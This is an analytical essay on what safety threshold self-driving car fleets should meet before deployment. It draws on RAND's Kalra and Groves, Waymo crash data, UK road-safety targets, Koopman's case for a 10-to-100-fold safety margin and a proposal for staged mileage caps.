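In her testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Kalra (2017) argued that requiring self-driving cars to be nearly perfect before widespread use could deny them the experience they need to get there. When a human driver makes a mistake, usually only that driver learns from it, but a company can use one car's mistake to improve its whole fleet.

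One of Kalra's examples weakens her argument. Google's test cars handed control to a human about once every 600 miles in late 2014 and once every 2,800 miles a year later. She cautions that handovers are a difficult measure of safety. But if the change does reflect progress, the cars improved before any public release, with trained drivers at the wheel.

She also described "shadow mode", in which software in a human-driven car decides what it would do but doesn't control the car. Engineers compare its decisions with the driver's. A large fleet can collect this evidence in weeks or months without exposing anyone to the software's mistakes. The method still needs validation, and a company without many human-driven cars can't easily use it. The method also can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the software had been in control.

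Waymo's results suggest that a company needs public roads, but not a mass market, to improve its cars. Its reported reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths has grown from 85% after 56.7 million miles to 95% after 271.3 million. This is consistent with the cars learning, but the whole record contains only three such crashes, so the change could be due to chance.

Carmakers may improve safety more under a demanding rule than under a lenient one. Kalra warned in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that a human-level standard could lead makers to build cars "only as safe as required instead of as safe as possible". Waymo has gone well beyond human-level safety although no national rule required it to, perhaps because a bad crash would drive away customers and bring lawsuits. A company with less money or reputation to lose might stop sooner.

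Kalra's testimony also describes a case where strict rules seem to have helped. In the 1920s, commercial aviation had one death for every 13,500 miles flown, while the US government's Air Mail Service had one for every 789,000. The FAA attributes the difference to the government's strict safety programme. Mail planes may have carried fewer people, which would exaggerate the programme's effect, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 to one.

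### A human baseline that improves

Some critics think human-level safety is too low a bar, even if machines exceed it. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepts the evidence that Waymo crashes less often than people, but calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". British policy somewhat supports this view. The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* aims to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, compared with the average for 2022 to 2024. A government that considers most casualties avoidable can't easily treat the present rate as a good long-term target for machines.

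Suppose the human casualty rate per mile falls in a straight line from 100 at the start of 2026 to 35 at the end of 2035. A fleet that enters service in 2026 and never improves would lose its advantage as follows.

| Fleet's casualty rate | When human drivers catch up |
|---|---|
| 90 | Mid-2027 |
| 75 | Late 2029 |
| 50 | Late 2033 |
| 20 | Not by 2035 |

RAND's 10% margin would last about 18 months. The British target for children under 16 is a 70% cut, so a fleet would lose its advantage sooner for that age group.

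But the target may not be met. Many of the measures the UK government (2026) announced depend on changing behaviour such as drink driving, or on better training for young drivers. If regulators required a casualty rate of 35 now, they would keep a fleet with a rate of 50 off the road while human drivers were still close to 100. Human-level safety is too low as a permanent target, but that does not justify leaving people in more dangerous cars until 2035.

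### Safer human-driven cars

Driver-assistance systems such as automatic braking could also reduce road deaths. Streetsblog California's *Study* (2023) reports an estimate by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, that these systems could prevent up to 250,000 deaths between 2021 and 2050, or 22% of the expected total. If they cut the human death rate by 22%, a self-driving fleet 10% safer than today's drivers would cause about 15% more deaths than human drivers using these systems.

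The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies* stresses how uncertain such estimates are, because they depend on people buying the systems and keeping them switched on. A mandate would reduce that uncertainty. According to the road safety charity Brake, Britain's strategy includes fitting life-saving technology as standard in all new cars.

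Speed limiters could also save more lives than a modestly safer self-driving system. In the United States, 26% of fatal crashes involve speeding. If limiters in every car prevented half of the deaths in those crashes, they would save about 4,800 people a year. Replacing every human driver with a system 10% safer would save about 3,700. Both would take years to spread, but limiters would not require software that can drive.

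Whether these alternatives belong in the comparison depends on who decides. A legislature can require limiters, and a city can spend money on buses instead of making room for robotaxis. An official who can only approve or reject a fleet can do neither. Streetsblog USA cites a finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers, but if that official rejects a fleet because buses are safer, some of the fleet's passengers will go back to ordinary cars.

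The official should still use a forecast of human driving that includes automatic braking, because drivers will have it whether or not the fleet is approved. RAND's model accepts such a forecast as an input. Kalra warned in testimony that driver assistance could reduce the added benefit of full automation. That would weaken the case for early release when the self-driving system is only slightly safer than people.

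### The case against delay

In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argues that people hold machines to an unfair standard. He begins with the San Francisco blackout, when news reports showed stalled Waymos. He says that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day (about 100 at the 2025 rate), and that these deaths don't make the news. In his view, drivers compare the machines with an idealised version of themselves, and people die because the resulting distrust slows adoption.

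Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol also organised the clinicians' letter, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). The letter urges state and federal authorities to act on the safety evidence, but also supports safer roads, speed enforcement and public transport.

The daily death toll is a poor measure of the harm from a particular delay, because most of those deaths happen where no robotaxi operates. At Waymo's present pace of 200 million miles a year, halting its service for a year would lead to about 40 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths, assuming human drivers drove all of those miles instead. The harm would be much greater if the halt set back the technology's spread by a year, because the country would eventually lose a year of benefits at full scale. If self-driving cars drove 80% of miles with a death rate 80% lower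 than human drivers', that loss would be about 23,000 lives.

Slotkin's argument is therefore strongest against delays that slow the growth of a fleet with a long, good safety record. It is much weaker for approving an untested system, since Waymo's results don't show how safe another company's cars are. A short pause to fix a known fault may lead to few additional deaths if the company can keep building and testing cars meanwhile.

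### If an early disaster sets the technology back

Kalra and Groves suggested that requiring cars to be only 10% safer than human drivers may be too permissive, given what people expect of machines, and that a middle ground "may prove to save the most lives overall". This seems to contradict their results, in which the lowest bar always saved the most lives in the long term. They suggested a middle ground because they worried about a public backlash. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves feared that early deaths could put the whole technology "on ice for 20 years".

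The simplified version of RAND's model gives a rough idea of how likely a backlash must be to justify waiting. If the cars go on sale five years later, when they are already 50% safer, and still become 90% safer by 2035, about 160,000 more people die by 2070. A backlash with the same effect as waiting until 2040 would lead to about 520,000 additional deaths. The five-year wait is then worthwhile only if it eliminates a backlash risk of at least 30%.

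Backlashes so far have been much smaller. An Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Cruise no longer exists, but Waymo kept growing. China's halt to new permits after the Wuhan stoppage lasted about three months. But none of these events killed many people at once, and a fault or attack that did might lead to a much longer halt. RAND's model doesn't include hackers taking over the cars, so it leaves out some of the disasters most likely to cause a long halt.

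In testimony, Kalra draws a lesson from the history of airbags. In 1977, NHTSA expected them to save about 9,000 lives a year. By the late 2000s, they were saving 2,000 to 3,000, partly because far more people had begun to wear seat belts. Airbags also killed 291 people between 1990 and July 2008, many of them children, small women or elderly people. These deaths happened mainly because the safety standard required enough force to protect an adult man without a seat belt.

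The airbag deaths caused a backlash, but airbags stayed in cars and have saved tens of thousands of lives. Airbags improved with use, as Kalra and Groves expect self-driving cars to do. But in the meantime, some people died because of the rule. A safety standard for self-driving cars based only on total deaths could repeat that mistake.

### A margin of 10 to 100 times

Koopman would set the bar much higher than Kalra and Groves. *The case for AVs being 10 to 100 times safer* (2023), a book excerpt on his Safe Autonomy blog, proposes that engineers design large fleets to be 10 to 100 times as safe as human drivers, though they wouldn't have to prove a hundredfold improvement. He expects that errors in the safety estimate and unusually risky driving conditions could easily offset a tenfold improvement. The other factor of ten allows for people's high expectations and the chance of an unlucky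 early crash.

Engineers routinely add such margins. They might build a structure with twice the strength it needs, but software has no obvious equivalent. Koopman observes that doubling the lines of code may just double the number of defects.

His reasons are not equally good for a regulator. Uncertainty about the true death rate affects how many people die, so a cautious regulator should allow for it. Brand damage and lawsuit costs mainly concern the company, although a loss of public trust would also matter to a regulator if it slowed a technology that saves lives.

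Achieving a hundredfold improvement would justify only a short wait. The table applies the earlier break-even formula to successive improvements, again assuming a ten-year period, immediate adoption and no later improvement.

| Improvement | Extra lives saved per year | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 50% fewer deaths | 14,700 | 8 years |
| From 50% to 90% (10 times as safe) | 14,700 | 4.4 years |
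| From 90% to 99% (100 times as safe) | 3,300 | 11 months |

If an authority knew that a fleet was ten times as safe as human drivers, it should not wait more than 11 months for a fleet a hundred times as safe. But the authority may have only the company's estimate, and if that estimate is ten times too high, the fleet would be no safer than human drivers. The safety margin therefore makes most sense before release, and the authority can reduce it as the fleet builds up a crash record.

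### A bar that rises

Kalra's testimony proposed lower safety thresholds for early demonstrations in controlled conditions and higher ones for widespread use. She compared this with drug approval, in which each phase exposes more people and requires stronger evidence. She also drew a comparison with teenage drivers, who need experience to become safe but must accept restrictions while they gain it.

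Suppose an authority let a new fleet drive up to 100 million miles a year if it was at least as safe as the average driver. To drive up to 10 billion miles, the fleet would need a death rate no more than half the human rate, and to drive more than that, no more than a fifth. At the 2025 human rate, a fleet that just met each requirement would cause at most about one death a year in the first stage and 55 in the second. The company could learn on public roads from the start, but it would have to make the fleet safer before driving more miles than each stage allows. This answers Kalra's concern that makers will stop improving safety once they have passed, at least for companies that want a large fleet.

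At the lowest stage, the authority could not use deaths to prove safety. The rule of three requires 270 million miles without a death, which would take nearly three years at the mileage cap. The authority would have to start with injuries, tests and the company's safety case, and leave some room for error.

The required safety level could also rise by date, for instance in line with Britain's 2035 target. That would give manufacturers a clear schedule, but enforcing it against cars already in service could cause more deaths. If a fleet was 70% safer than human drivers when the requirement reached 80%, ordering it off the road would raise expected deaths from 3.3 to 11 per billion miles. It would be better to refuse the company permission for more cars until it improved the ones it had.

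A limit set as a fraction of the human death rate would rise when people drive worse, as Americans did during the pandemic. The authority could prevent this by basing the limit on the lowest rate recorded so far. A fleet required to halve the 2014 rate would then still have had to stay below 0.54 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021.
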